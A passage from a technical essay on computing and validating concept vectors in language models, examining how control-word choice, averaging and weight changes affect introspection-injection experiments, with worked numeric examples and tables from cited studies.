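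Averaging over several prompts, such as "What is bread?" and "Write a line about bread", would reduce the part of the vector that depends on the reply. It would not reduce the parts that depend on the word's frequency, spelling or grammatical number, because the same word appears in every prompt. To reduce those, a researcher would also have to vary the word, for example by using "loaf" or the French "pain", but these don't mean exactly the same thing as "bread".

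Using many contexts also has a drawback. Schiekiera and colleagues compared activations from one fixed question about a noun's meaning with averages over 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun. Similarities between nouns correlated at 0.43 with the model's own choices of related words when the activations came from the fixed question, but at 0.35 when they came from the averages, probably because ordinary sentences mix different senses and topics. A single prompt keeps the noun in focus, but the vector then retains whatever is specific to that prompt.

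## How much does the choice of control words matter?

Switching to a different control set adds the same vector to every concept vector. If both sets are large and come from the same kind of words, the added vector is short and hardly matters. If the sets contain different kinds of words, the added vector can be as long as the concept vectors.

### The same shift for every concept

Let m be the average of one control set and m′ the average of another. The vector for a noun c is h(c) − m with the first set and h(c) − m′ with the second, so

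v′(c) = v(c) + (m − m′)

The added vector, m − m′, doesn't depend on c. In the "bread" example, the average of "desks", "rivers" and "courage" was (10, 1, 1). Suppose a researcher replaces them with three foods whose average is (10, 3, 5). Every concept vector then changes by (0, −2, −4):

| | Original control set | Three foods |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "bread", from (10, 4, 5) | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 1, 0) |
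| Vector for "milk", from (10, 2, 6) | (0, 1, 5) | (0, −1, 1) |
| "bread" minus "milk" | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Cosine similarity of "bread" and "milk" | 0.90 | −0.71 |

Changing the control words changes the direction and length of each concept vector, and the cosine similarity between two of them. The difference between the two vectors stays the same because the control average cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For example, the vectors for "bread" and "milk" are similar when the control words are things like "desk" and "river", because both are foods, but nearly opposite when the control words are other foods.

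Some published results therefore depend on the control set less than others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a linear regression on the concept vectors of Gemma 3 27B explained 44% of the variation in how often the model detected each concept. The researchers first subtracted the mean of all 500 concept vectors, which cancels any shift from the control words, so another control set would have given the regression the same inputs. A different set could still have changed the detection rates that the regression predicted, because the researchers injected the vectors with the shift included.

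When concepts are scored by dot product, changing the control words adds the same amount to every concept's score at a given token, so the ranking of concepts at that token stays the same. The added amount differs between tokens, so the ranking of tokens for one concept can change. With cosine similarity, the ranking of concepts can also change, because the score is divided by the length of the concept vector, and changing the control words affects that length differently for each concept.

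When Lindsey tested whether a model could "think about" aquariums, he used vectors for a list of unrelated words as the comparison. He calls these "control words", but they are separate from the baseline, which he subtracted from the vectors for both aquariums and the control words.

When a concept vector is injected, changing the control set amounts to adding a second vector, α(m − m′), to the activation. This second vector is the same on every trial with an injection and absent from trials without one. At strength α = 4, it is four times as long as m − m′, the difference between the two control averages.

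When researchers rescale their vectors to a fixed length, a noun close to the control average can be injected at full strength even though its vector reflects a small and perhaps unreliable difference. In the example, the "bread" vector shrinks from length 5 to length 1 when the control words are foods, so rescaling it to length 5 would magnify it fivefold.

### How many control words are enough?

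We can estimate the effect of the control set's size with a simple model. The shared offset cancels, so we only need x(c), the part specific to noun c. If every x(c) has length 1 and the parts of different nouns are independent, their dot products average to zero, and the mean over n control nouns, x̄, has a squared length of about 1/n.

Take two unrelated concepts, c and d, with the same control set. Their vectors are x(c) − x̄ and x(d) − x̄. In the dot product, every term averages to zero except x̄ · x̄, which is 1/n. Each vector has a squared length of 1 + 1/n, so their expected cosine similarity is approximately

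(1/n) / (1 + 1/n) = 1/(n + 1)

Now take one concept with two separate control sets of n nouns each. The only term that remains in the dot product is x(c) · x(c), which is 1, so the cosine similarity is

1 / (1 + 1/n) = n/(n + 1)

| Control words (n) | Two unrelated concepts, same control set | One concept, two separate control sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
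| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With "desks" as the only control word, the vectors for "bread" and "courage" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because the same "desks" activation is subtracted from both. With 100 control words, this artificial similarity almost disappears.

Using more than about 50 control words brings only small gains. Hahami and colleagues used 50 control words for 500 concrete nouns. Under the same assumptions, a vector based on 50 words has a cosine similarity of 0.985 with one based on 100 other words. Zou and colleagues averaged over every English word they considered eligible, but a random sample of 100 of those words would give nearly the same vectors, with an expected cosine similarity of 0.995.

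Real nouns don't satisfy the assumptions. Lindsey's control list contains "stars", "galaxies", "nebulae" and "universes", as well as both "marble" and "marbles". Related words like these leave more of their common meaning in the average than independent words would. The vectors also vary in length. Among those that Macar and colleagues computed, the standard deviation of the lengths was about a fifth of the mean.

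The parts of the vectors specific to each noun also lie mostly along a few directions. The cosine similarities between Macar and colleagues' concept vectors have a standard deviation of 0.281, about what random directions in only 13 dimensions would give. The formula therefore describes an average over many pairs, and individual pairs can be far from it.

The average was 0.032, which is about three times the 0.01 that the formula predicts for 100 control words and matches what it predicts for about 30. This is still small compared with the differences between pairs, so the number of control words was probably not a serious problem in that study.

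### Control words of the wrong kind

Adding more words doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Suppose the control nouns differ as a group from the concept nouns, so that each concept vector contains the noun's own part, of length 1, plus a common mismatch of length d. If the mismatch is perpendicular to the nouns' own parts, two unrelated concepts have a dot product of d², and each vector has a squared length of 1 + d². Their cosine similarity is therefore

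d² / (1 + d²)

This is 0.01 for d = 0.1, 0.2 for d = 0.5, 0.5 for d = 1 and 0.8 for d = 2. The earlier formula is the special case d = 1/√n, where the mismatch comes only from random sampling. Doubling the number of household objects in a control set reduces that random error, but the set's average will still be an average for household objects.

If the concept is "justice" and the control words are household objects, the vector contains both what sets justice apart from other abstract nouns and what sets abstract nouns apart from household objects. The vectors for "patience" and "irony" also contain the second part. If this shared part is as long as the part specific to each noun, the vectors for unrelated abstract nouns have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a model that reacts to the "justice" vector may be reacting to abstractness in general.

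If the control set mixes abstract and concrete nouns, part of the difference between them remains in the vectors for both groups, as it does with singular and plural nouns. Roughly 14 of Lindsey's 100 control words are clearly abstract, such as "justice", "poverty" and "patience". With this list, the vector for an abstract noun therefore keeps about 86% of the difference, and the vector for a concrete noun contains about 14% of it in the opposite direction.

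The choice of control words may matter a lot. Macar and colleagues measured how far activations for various prompts lie along the direction that separates often-detected concepts from rarely detected ones. Prompts about concrete objects averaged +2,661, and prompts about abstract concepts averaged −2,777. The gap of 5,438 is larger than the average length of their concept vectors, which is 4,664. The gap between noun prompts may be smaller, since they differ only in the noun.

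If the gap were that large, replacing a control set that is 14% abstract with one that is half abstract would shift every vector by about 2,000 along this direction, towards the end where the model detects concepts more often. The choice of control words could therefore change detection rates for all nouns.

A mostly concrete control set could also affect comparisons between types of nouns. According to Thompson and colleagues, Lindsey's models identified abstract nouns more than twice as often as concrete ones. The abstractness left in the vectors could explain part of this difference. But Gemma 3 27B did best on concrete nouns such as "garlic", "thunderstorms" and "scorpions", and never detected "irony", "karma" or "skepticism". The control set alone is therefore unlikely to determine which type of noun a model detects best.

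The right control set also depends on the question. Suppose the activation for "dog" contains a part of length 3 that all animals share and a perpendicular part of length 4 that is specific to dogs. If the control words are nouns of all kinds, with hardly any animals, both parts remain. The vector has length 5, and its cosine similarity with the vector for another animal with the same structure is 9/25, or 0.36. If the control words are animals, only the dog-specific part remains, and the similarity falls to 0. The two "dog" vectors, one from each control set, have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

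Lindsey's list would give a vector close to the first one. Only three of its 100 entries are animals ("dogs" once and "butterflies" twice), so a vector for "cats" would keep 97% of the animal part.

Animals are better control words for telling whether a model represents a dog rather than a wolf. Nouns of all kinds are safer for injection into an unrelated prompt, because subtracting the average animal's activation leaves only the dog-specific part. Adding that part to an average animal's activation gives the activation for "dog", but adding it to an average noun's activation leaves out the animal part.

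The same choice arises for concepts other than nouns. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) separates the vector for an ethical framework, measured against neutral text, into a generic component and one specific to the framework. If vectors for competing frameworks are interchangeable, as the title states, the generic component may account for most of their effect. Using neutral text as the control leaves that component in the vector. Subtracting one framework's vector from another's removes it, because the subtraction cancels the neutral average and whatever the two vectors have in common.

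A category component can also inflate success rates when the grading is lenient. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* used a language model to grade answers and told it to accept related concepts, including "hamburger" for "food" and "animal" for "deer". A model could therefore get credit for "deer" by recognising only that the vector is about an animal.

### Drawing both lists from one population

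The simplest way to avoid a mismatch between the control nouns and the concept nouns is to split them at random. Thompson and colleagues split their 500 nouns this way, so their two groups differ only by chance. In the simple model, the average of 100 control nouns differs from the population average by about a tenth of the length of a typical noun's own part.

The nouns chosen to resemble Lindsey's in properties such as abstractness were those with the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the average ratings of Lindsey's nouns. This distance gives more weight to deviations in properties that vary little among Lindsey's nouns, and it accounts for correlations between properties. When two nouns were too similar, such as "stealing" and "robbery", only the one closer to the average was kept.

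Matching on these ratings makes the results easier to compare with Lindsey's, but it doesn't control for other differences, such as how many of the nouns are foods. The random split makes the control average suit the concept nouns, and a random split of any other 500 nouns would do this just as well.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) made a smaller change, converting Lindsey's control words to the singular for use with concepts such as "octopus" and "kettle". This keeps the difference between singular and plural nouns out of the vectors. But they used the same list for 13 categories of concepts, including famous people, cities, nationalities and school subjects. The vectors for "french" and "italian" therefore also contain whatever distinguishes nationalities in general from control words such as "desk" and "fog".

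The control set of Zou and colleagues may have a similar mismatch. They filtered the vocabulary by language and word length but list no criterion that restricts it to nouns. If the control set includes verbs and adjectives, every noun's vector contains some of what distinguishes nouns from other words.

Having the same word in both the concept list and the control list matters much less. Lindsey compared categories of words using 50 concrete and 50 abstract nouns. Five of the concrete nouns ("chairs", "desks", "bicycles", "tables" and "needles") and five of the abstract ones ("justice", "time", "courage", "knowledge" and "intelligence") are also control words. This overlap shortens their vectors by 1% without changing the direction, so an injection at strength 4 is effectively at 3.96, a negligible difference. Including many words related to a concept in the control list has a larger effect.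 Seven of Lindsey's control words are foods, so the vector for "bread" loses 7% of what foods have in common.

A researcher can check for a general mismatch between the control words and the concepts by averaging all the concept vectors. If the control words suit the concepts, the vectors should nearly cancel, leaving a short average. The 500 vectors of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have a mean cosine similarity of 0.032, so their average has a length of about 0.18 when each vector is scaled to length 1. The formula predicts about 0.11 for 100 independent control words and 500 concepts, so any mismatch common to all the concepts is small.

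This check can miss mismatches that differ between groups of concepts. If half the concepts are abstract and half concrete, and the control set is also an even mixture, every abstract vector contains a component for abstractness and every concrete vector contains the opposite component. These components cancel, so the average is close to zero.

### Would the results survive another control set?

A concept vector depends on the control set as well as the noun, so an effect that researchers attribute to "bread" could partly come from the words they subtracted. If a model stopped reporting the injection when researchers used another control set, the original result would be partly an artefact of the first set. Even if many control sets gave the same result, something those sets have in common might be part of the explanation.

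The objection applies more strongly to detecting an injection than to naming the concept. Detection doesn't require identifying the noun, so a component common to all the vectors could in principle produce it. But the control average is the same on every trial, whether the vector is for "bread" or "justice", so it can't by itself explain why a model names the right concept, which Lindsey required for a success. It could still make successes more or less common by moving activations towards or away from the direction that affects detection.

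Such a component could also push a model towards the same wrong answer each time. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Qwen3 235B named "apple" in 74.8% of the cases where it detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept. The model's defaults are a more likely explanation, because Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B reliably reported apples when they called the trial "Trial 30". The explanation is less clear for Llama 3.1 405B, because "apple" was also its most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, but it rarely said "apple" when asked for a word. Repeating the experiment with another control set would show whether the subtraction contributes.

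One reply to the objection is that different large control sets give nearly the same vector. In the table above, vectors for the same noun computed with two separate random sets of 100 words have an expected cosine similarity of 0.99, and the similarity approaches 1 as the sets grow. A difference this small is unlikely to change a model's behaviour much.

The averages of two control sets converge as the sets grow only if both sets come from the same population. For example, a thousand household objects and a thousand abstract nouns would each give a precise average, but the two averages would differ. If one set represents the concept's population and the other has a mismatch of d = 1, the two vectors for a noun have an expected cosine similarity of 0.66 with 10 words in each set and 0.70 with 100. The expected similarity never rises above 0.71, however large the sets are.

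No published study appears to have repeated an injection experiment while changing only the control set. Comparing existing studies can't settle the question, because they also differ in models, layers, prompts or injection strengths. Their results do suggest that the basic effect doesn't depend on one particular list of control words. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect vectors measured mostly against household objects and common items, and Thompson and colleagues succeeded with randomly chosen control nouns.

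An experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closest to a direct test. It injected the difference between the vectors for two concepts from the same category. The control average cancels in this difference, so it can't be responsible for the result. Gemma 3 27B detected both the difference and its opposite for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts and 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected ones. The model can therefore detect some directions that contain nothing from the control set. However, the experiment measured only detection, and each vector in effect had a single, closely related control word.

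Some evidence also suggests that detection tolerates small changes in direction. A model that Rivera and Africa trained still detected 96% of their geometric-median vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the originals. A new random set of 100 control words should change the direction less than that. An untrained model might be more sensitive, since it detects injections less reliably.

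Much larger changes in direction can matter. When Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random directions of the same length, models located the injection less often than chance. The comparison favours the concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that models located most accurately, but it shows that a vector's length alone isn't enough for models to locate the injection.

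A simple, direct test would be to keep the concepts, prompts, layer and strength fixed and compare several random control sets with sets made up only of household objects, animals or abstract nouns. The concept nouns wouldn't need new recordings, because each new control average just shifts the existing vectors. Injecting only m − m′, the difference between two control averages, would show whether the model reports a thought when no concept vector is added.

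## How can one check that a vector stands for its concept?

The recipe returns a vector for any word, even a nonsense word, so labelling a vector "bread" is not evidence that it represents bread. Researchers check a vector by looking at which tokens it makes more likely, by adding it to the model's activations to see whether the model mentions the concept, and by measuring whether it aligns with the activations on new text about the concept. They also repeat experiments with random vectors of the same length. A vector can pass some of these tests and fail others.

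### Which tokens does it favour?

After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with a list of numbers for that token. The logit lens applies this step directly to a concept vector, skipping the layers in between. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector would make more likely if no later layer changed it.

Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test on their emotion vectors. The "sad" vector made "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely, and the "desperate" vector did the same for "urgent" and "bankrupt". The tokens that the vectors made least likely were less clearly related to the emotion. For "angry", they included "exciting", but also "adventure" and "postpon".

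Listing the tokens that a vector favours takes very little compute, but it can miss most of the vector's effect because it leaves out everything the later layers do. In the Gemma 2 9B model that Rivera and Africa trained to detect injections, the vector for "anger" had a score of −1.7 for the token "Yes". They estimated that the change this vector causes by the final layer had a score of +95.8.

Noun vectors also differ in how strongly they favour the tokens of their own name. Macar and colleagues call this verbalizability in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.605 with a vector's position along the direction that separates often-detected from rarely detected concepts. If a vector's verbalizability is low, the vector may be poor, or the model may represent the meaning at that layer without yet favouring the word as output.

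### Does adding it bring up the concept?

Lindsey says a vector "represents" a word in the sense that injecting it strongly enough makes the model's responses reflect the word. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked their vectors this way before using them.

A vector could pass a test merely by making the model more likely to say the concept's name, especially in a late layer. It is better evidence that the vector stands for the concept if the model brings up related ideas. When Lindsey injected the vector for "secrecy", Claude Opus 4.1 described a thought about concealment and privacy without using the word "secrecy".

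Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also ran a test in which promoting the concept's word wouldn't help, because the answer was a digit. They injected a vector during an earlier turn of the conversation, removed it, and asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. With the prompt that worked best, and judged by its probabilities at a late layer, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time. It never identified "cats" or "bread", even though the "cat" vector had made it talk about cats. These failures may not be due to the vectors, because the results also depended on the prompt, and with a different one the rate for "death" was only 6%.

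### Does it align with new text?

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the most thorough reading tests, on vectors for emotions. They computed each vector from the average activations on stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters feeling that emotion, minus the average over all emotions. To test the vectors, they searched a large collection of other documents and confirmed that the passages most aligned with each vector illustrated the right emotion.

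Another test used scenarios that never named the emotion, such as a message from someone with no savings who has just received an eviction notice. The activation just before the reply generally aligned best with the intended vector, in this case "desperate". A further test varied only the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and the vector readings changed with it. Since the other words stayed the same, the readings can't have depended only on emotional vocabulary.

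The "loving" vector aligned with every scenario, probably because the model was about to write a sympathetic reply. Properties unrelated to emotion also affected some readings. To reduce this effect, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the directions that accounted for half of the variance, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. Their main findings also held without this step.

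A similar test for "bread" would use passages about dough, crusts and bakeries that never contain the word, and compare them with passages about other foods. Lindsey found that activations aligned with the "aquariums" vector, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt included an instruction to think about aquariums.

### Do random vectors do the same?

Any large disturbance might change a model's answers, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced each concept vector with a random direction of the same length and kept everything else the same. On average over 16 prompts, nine concepts and ten repetitions, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" to the question about an injection by 21.1 percentage points, and random vectors by 0.24. With one prompt, however, random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for concept vectors. These concept vectors came from paired prompts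 and principal components, so the result doesn't directly test vectors made by subtracting a control average.

Lindsey compared random vectors with mean-subtracted concept vectors. Claude Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it detected only 9 in 100. With concept vectors, it succeeded about 20% of the time at strength 2, even though success also required naming the concept correctly.

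Concept vectors also differ from random vectors in their effect when used for training. Hahami and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to say which of ten sentences they had altered. Training on concept vectors raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%, while training on random vectors raised it only to 14.9%.

But beating random vectors doesn't show that a vector has the right label. Lindsey also injected the negatives of concept vectors, and at strength 4 the model detected them about as often as the originals. The words it then produced, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. The negative of the "bread" vector doesn't represent bread, so a high detection rate doesn't show that a vector represents its concept.

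A vector for a different concept is a harder control than noise, because it also comes from the model's own activations. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* reports such a test on 14 open models. For example, a model was asked whether it detected a thought about oceans while it was injected with either the "oceans" vector or the vector for a very different concept, such as "masquerades". The matching vector did not shift the answer towards "yes" significantly more than the mismatched one in any of the models.

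Hahami and colleagues found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" even to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, this shift had a correlation of 0.999 with the shift for the question about injected thoughts. In such models, one can learn almost nothing about the vector from a "yes". The swap is still useful with other tests. The model should mention bread more often with a "bread" vector than with a "milk" vector, and the "bread" vector should align better with text about bread.

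### What a comparison of extraction methods can show

Rivera and Africa tested the geometric medians, logistic regression and principal components described earlier, along with other methods, on the Gemma 2 9B model they had trained on noun-minus-average vectors. For methods that needed several examples per concept, they used 17 different prompts.

| How they computed the vector | Cosine similarity with noun minus average | Detection rate |
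|---|---|---|
| Noun minus control average | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Difference of cluster centroids | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
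| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model detected vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original (about 37 degrees away) as often as the kind it had trained on. At 0.70 (46 degrees) the rate was clearly lower, and at 0.29 (73 degrees) it was close to zero. So the model had learned to recognise a range of directions around each noun-minus-average vector, rather than memorising exact vectors or reacting to every disturbance.

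The training favoured any method whose directions are close to noun minus average, so the table doesn't rank the methods by how well they capture a concept. The 0% for random directions also comes partly from the training, because in one-eighth of the detection examples Rivera and Africa injected random noise and taught the model to report nothing. A fair ranking would need a test that doesn't depend on any one method, such as how well each direction aligns with new text about the concept.

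### Nouns, sentences and opposites

Hahami and colleagues used the noun recipe for concrete nouns, and sets of sentences for 500 more abstract concepts. For each abstract concept, they averaged the activations over 20 sentences that express it and subtracted the average over 20 sentences that express a contrasting one. For deterministic versus probabilistic algorithms, one set includes a sentence about an algorithm that always gives the same output for the same input, and the other includes a sentence about Monte Carlo simulations.

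Averaging over 20 sentences reduces the peculiarities of any one, and the sentences show the concept in use. But the contrast removes what the two sides share, so the example vector captures little about algorithms in general. A different contrast would give a different vector. The sentences can also differ in style or length, especially when a language model writes most of them, as GPT-4.1 did here.

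The negative of a vector made from contrasting prompts has a clear meaning, so researchers can also check whether subtracting the vector has the opposite effect. But constructing the pairs takes more judgement. Lindsey began with contrasting pairs and acknowledged that he chose the prompts and strengths for the examples deliberately. He switched to nouns for the systematic tests because models may represent different concepts at different tokens in response to the same prompt.

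In the tests by Hahami and colleagues, the noun vectors and the sentence vectors gave broadly similar patterns across six models. This suggests that their findings don't depend on one method, but it doesn't show that both methods give the same direction for the same concept.

### When one direction is a poor summary

Averaging several differences can give a direction even when the differences hardly agree. Suppose two prompts about a concept give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with it. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, so (3, 0) describes this pair much better than the first.

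Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this kind of agreement matters in practice by computing vectors for 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the older model Llama 2 7B. Such vectors may work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual questions. The vectors were more reliable when the differences they came from pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, as it would if the representation were curved.

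Changing the prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven types of prompt, which gave clearly different directions but similar overall performance. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with another, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the behaviour rather than the wording.

The usual noun recipe uses one prompt per concept, which gives only one difference and so no way to measure agreement. A researcher could instead use several prompts, such as "Tell me about bread" and "What is bread?", each with its own control average. If the resulting vectors have low cosine similarities with one another, a single "bread" vector is a poor summary, however well it performs on the prompt it came from.

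### Can a vector steer towards a word without representing it?

The main objection to all these vectors is that a vector may make the model talk about bread without matching how the model ordinarily represents bread. In the running example, the vector for "bread" was (0, 3, 4). If the later layers ignore the third entry, adding (0, 3, −9) would have exactly the same effect on the output as adding (0, 3, 4), although the cosine similarity between the two is −0.57. The researcher can't tell from behaviour alone which of them is the representation.

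Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For a small injection, the change in the output scores is approximately Jv, where v is the vector and J is a matrix that records how the scores respond to each entry of the activation. If Ju = 0 for some other vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have nearly the same effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. When they added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector, classifier scores for the text changed by only about an eighth of a standard deviation on average.

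The evidence for full equivalence is weaker. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores 54–105% as much, which the classifiers were too coarse to detect. J also depends on the prompt, so a direction with no effect in one context may have one in another. Still, the result shows that two quite different vectors can look the same in the kind of test researchers often use.

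Other evidence suggests that, in practice, a vector can steer a model without representing its concept. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied function vectors, which are built from the outputs of attention heads and drive a model's performance on a task it learns from examples in the prompt. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The attention heads that represented the concept more consistently across formats were mostly not the ones that drove performance.

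The best reply is that a concept vector comes from the model's own activation for a prompt about the noun, rather than being chosen arbitrarily from all the directions that produce the right words. It therefore matches ordinary use in at least that prompt. Reading tests can then distinguish vectors that steer identically, such as (0, 3, 4) and (0, 3, −9) in the example, which align very differently with activations for new text about bread.

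Sofroniew and colleagues combined the two kinds of test. They first measured which of 64 activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, and how strongly each activity aligned with each emotion vector, without injecting anything. They then injected 35 of the vectors while the model read about some of the activities. Injecting "blissful" raised an activity's preference rating by 212 points on average, and injecting "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of injection correlated at 0.85 with the relationship between alignment and preference measured without injection. These directions therefore probably have something to do with the model's ordinary processing.

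This reply is stronger for the emotion vectors, each based on 1,200 stories, than for a noun vector based on one prompt. A vector can also pass both tests without matching the model's own representation of the concept. For example, text about bread might change only the third entry of the activation while later layers use only the second. The vector (0, 3, 4) would then pass the reading test because of its third entry and the steering test because of its second. To check for this, a researcher could remove the component along the vector from the activations while the model reads ordinary text. If the vector matches the model's own representation, predictions should get worse for text about bread and stay about the same for unrelated text.

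## Why does a concept vector belong to one set of weights?

A concept vector is computed from a model's activations, which depend on its weights. Thompson and colleagues therefore describe the vector as "necessarily defined relative to a set of model weights". After further training changes the weights, the same extraction method can give a different vector, and the old vector can affect the model differently.

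### The vector as a function of the weights

Written out with everything it depends on, the vector for a noun c is

v(c) = h(p(c); θ, ℓ) − (1/n) · [h(p(b₁); θ, ℓ) + … + h(p(bₙ); θ, ℓ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the layer, p for the prompt into which the researcher puts the noun, and b₁ to bₙ for the control nouns. A researcher can keep the layer, the prompt and the control nouns fixed during training, but the weights change at every step.

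Only the weights used up to layer ℓ affect the vector, because later layers add to the residual stream after that point. In the experiments by Thompson and colleagues, the token embeddings (the numbers each token starts with) and the first 42 layers of Gemma 3 27B produce the vectors. The other 20 layers and the final scoring of tokens determine what an injected vector does to the output. The earlier weights also influence this effect indirectly, because they produce the activation to which the researcher adds the vector.

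Different weights can give the same concept vectors. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey changes to the weights that leave a network's output exactly the same. For example, two neurons inside a layer can be swapped, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The layer still adds the same numbers to the residual stream, so every concept vector stays the same.

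### Three senses of "the same vector"

After training, "the same 'bread' vector" can mean three things:

- The same numbers: the researcher saved the vector before training and uses it again. This is the old vector.
- The same recipe: the researcher runs the noun and the control nouns through the current model. This gives the recomputed vector.
- The same role: text about bread still produces activations that align with the vector, and adding the vector still brings up bread.

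Before training, one vector can meet all three descriptions. Three simplified cases show how they come apart:

| What training does | Recomputed vector | Role of the old vector |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the layers after ℓ | identical to the old one | may change completely |
| Adds one constant to every activation at layer ℓ | identical to the old one | roughly the same |
| Rotates the whole activation space, with weights that compensate | may be perpendicular to the old one | lost; the recomputed vector has it instead |

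### When only the later layers change

If training changes only the layers after ℓ, the activations at layer ℓ stay the same for every prompt, so recomputing the concept vector gives the same result. But the later layers now process an injected vector with different weights. In the running example, the vector for "bread" is (0, 3, 4). Suppose the later layers score the word "bread" by taking the dot product of the activation with (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding the vector then raises the score by 5. If training changes (0, 0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8, −0.6), adding the same vector doesn't change the score.

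Ordinary fine-tuning may come fairly close to this case. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning mostly affects the top layers. A researcher can also create the case by training only the layers after the injection layer. The vectors then never need recomputing, but the later layers can still change how they use them. For example, the model might learn to name an injected "bread" vector while its later layers stop using that direction for ordinary text about bread.

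Experiments with trained vectors show how much the effect depends on the surrounding weights. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's performance in mathematics when added to its residual stream, and left the model's own weights unchanged. They then moved the vectors between related models. On their scale, 1 is the gain a model gets from its own vectors and 0 means no gain:

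| Vectors trained on | Added to | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 |

The same vectors from Qwen2.5 Math 7B helped one version of the 7B model and harmed another. These models differ in both their early and later layers, so the results don't show which weights were responsible. The vectors were also learned through training rather than computed by subtracting a control average.

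### When training adds a constant

Suppose instead that training adds the same vector t to every activation at layer ℓ. The noun's activation and the control average both gain t, so the subtraction cancels it. With t = (10, 0, 0), the example becomes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for "bread" | (10, 4, 5) | (20, 4, 5) |
| Control average | (10, 1, 1) | (20, 1, 1) |
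| Concept vector | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 3, 4) |

The cancellation fails if the researcher recomputes only one of the two activations. This is an easy mistake because one control average serves every noun, so the researcher may save it and reuse it. Subtracting the old average from the new activation gives (20, 4, 5) − (10, 1, 1) = (10, 3, 4), which is v + t instead of v.

If t is perpendicular to the concept vectors and d times as long, the mixed vector has a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + d²) with the correct one. The mixed vectors for two unrelated concepts have a cosine similarity of d²/(1 + d²) with each other, as they would with control words of the wrong kind. In the example, d = 2:

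| Length of t relative to the concept vector (d) | Mixed vector and correct vector | Mixed vectors for two unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

Subtracting the new average from an old activation is just as bad, because it gives v − t. For d = 2, the two kinds of mixed vector for the same noun have a cosine similarity of −0.6. Averaging the vectors for many concepts would reveal either mistake, since the average would be close to t or −t instead of zero.

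Even with the correct vector, a constant added to the activations can make readings misleading. In the example, the cosine similarity between the activation for "bread" and the "bread" vector falls from 0.54 to 0.30 because the activation has become longer in another direction, although the model represents bread exactly as before. Subtracting the current control average from the activation before measuring the similarity avoids this problem.

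The constant can also weaken injections. The "bread" vector is about half as long as the control average before training and a quarter as long afterwards. The same injection strength may therefore have less effect in a model that rescales activations before using them.

### How realistic is a constant shift?

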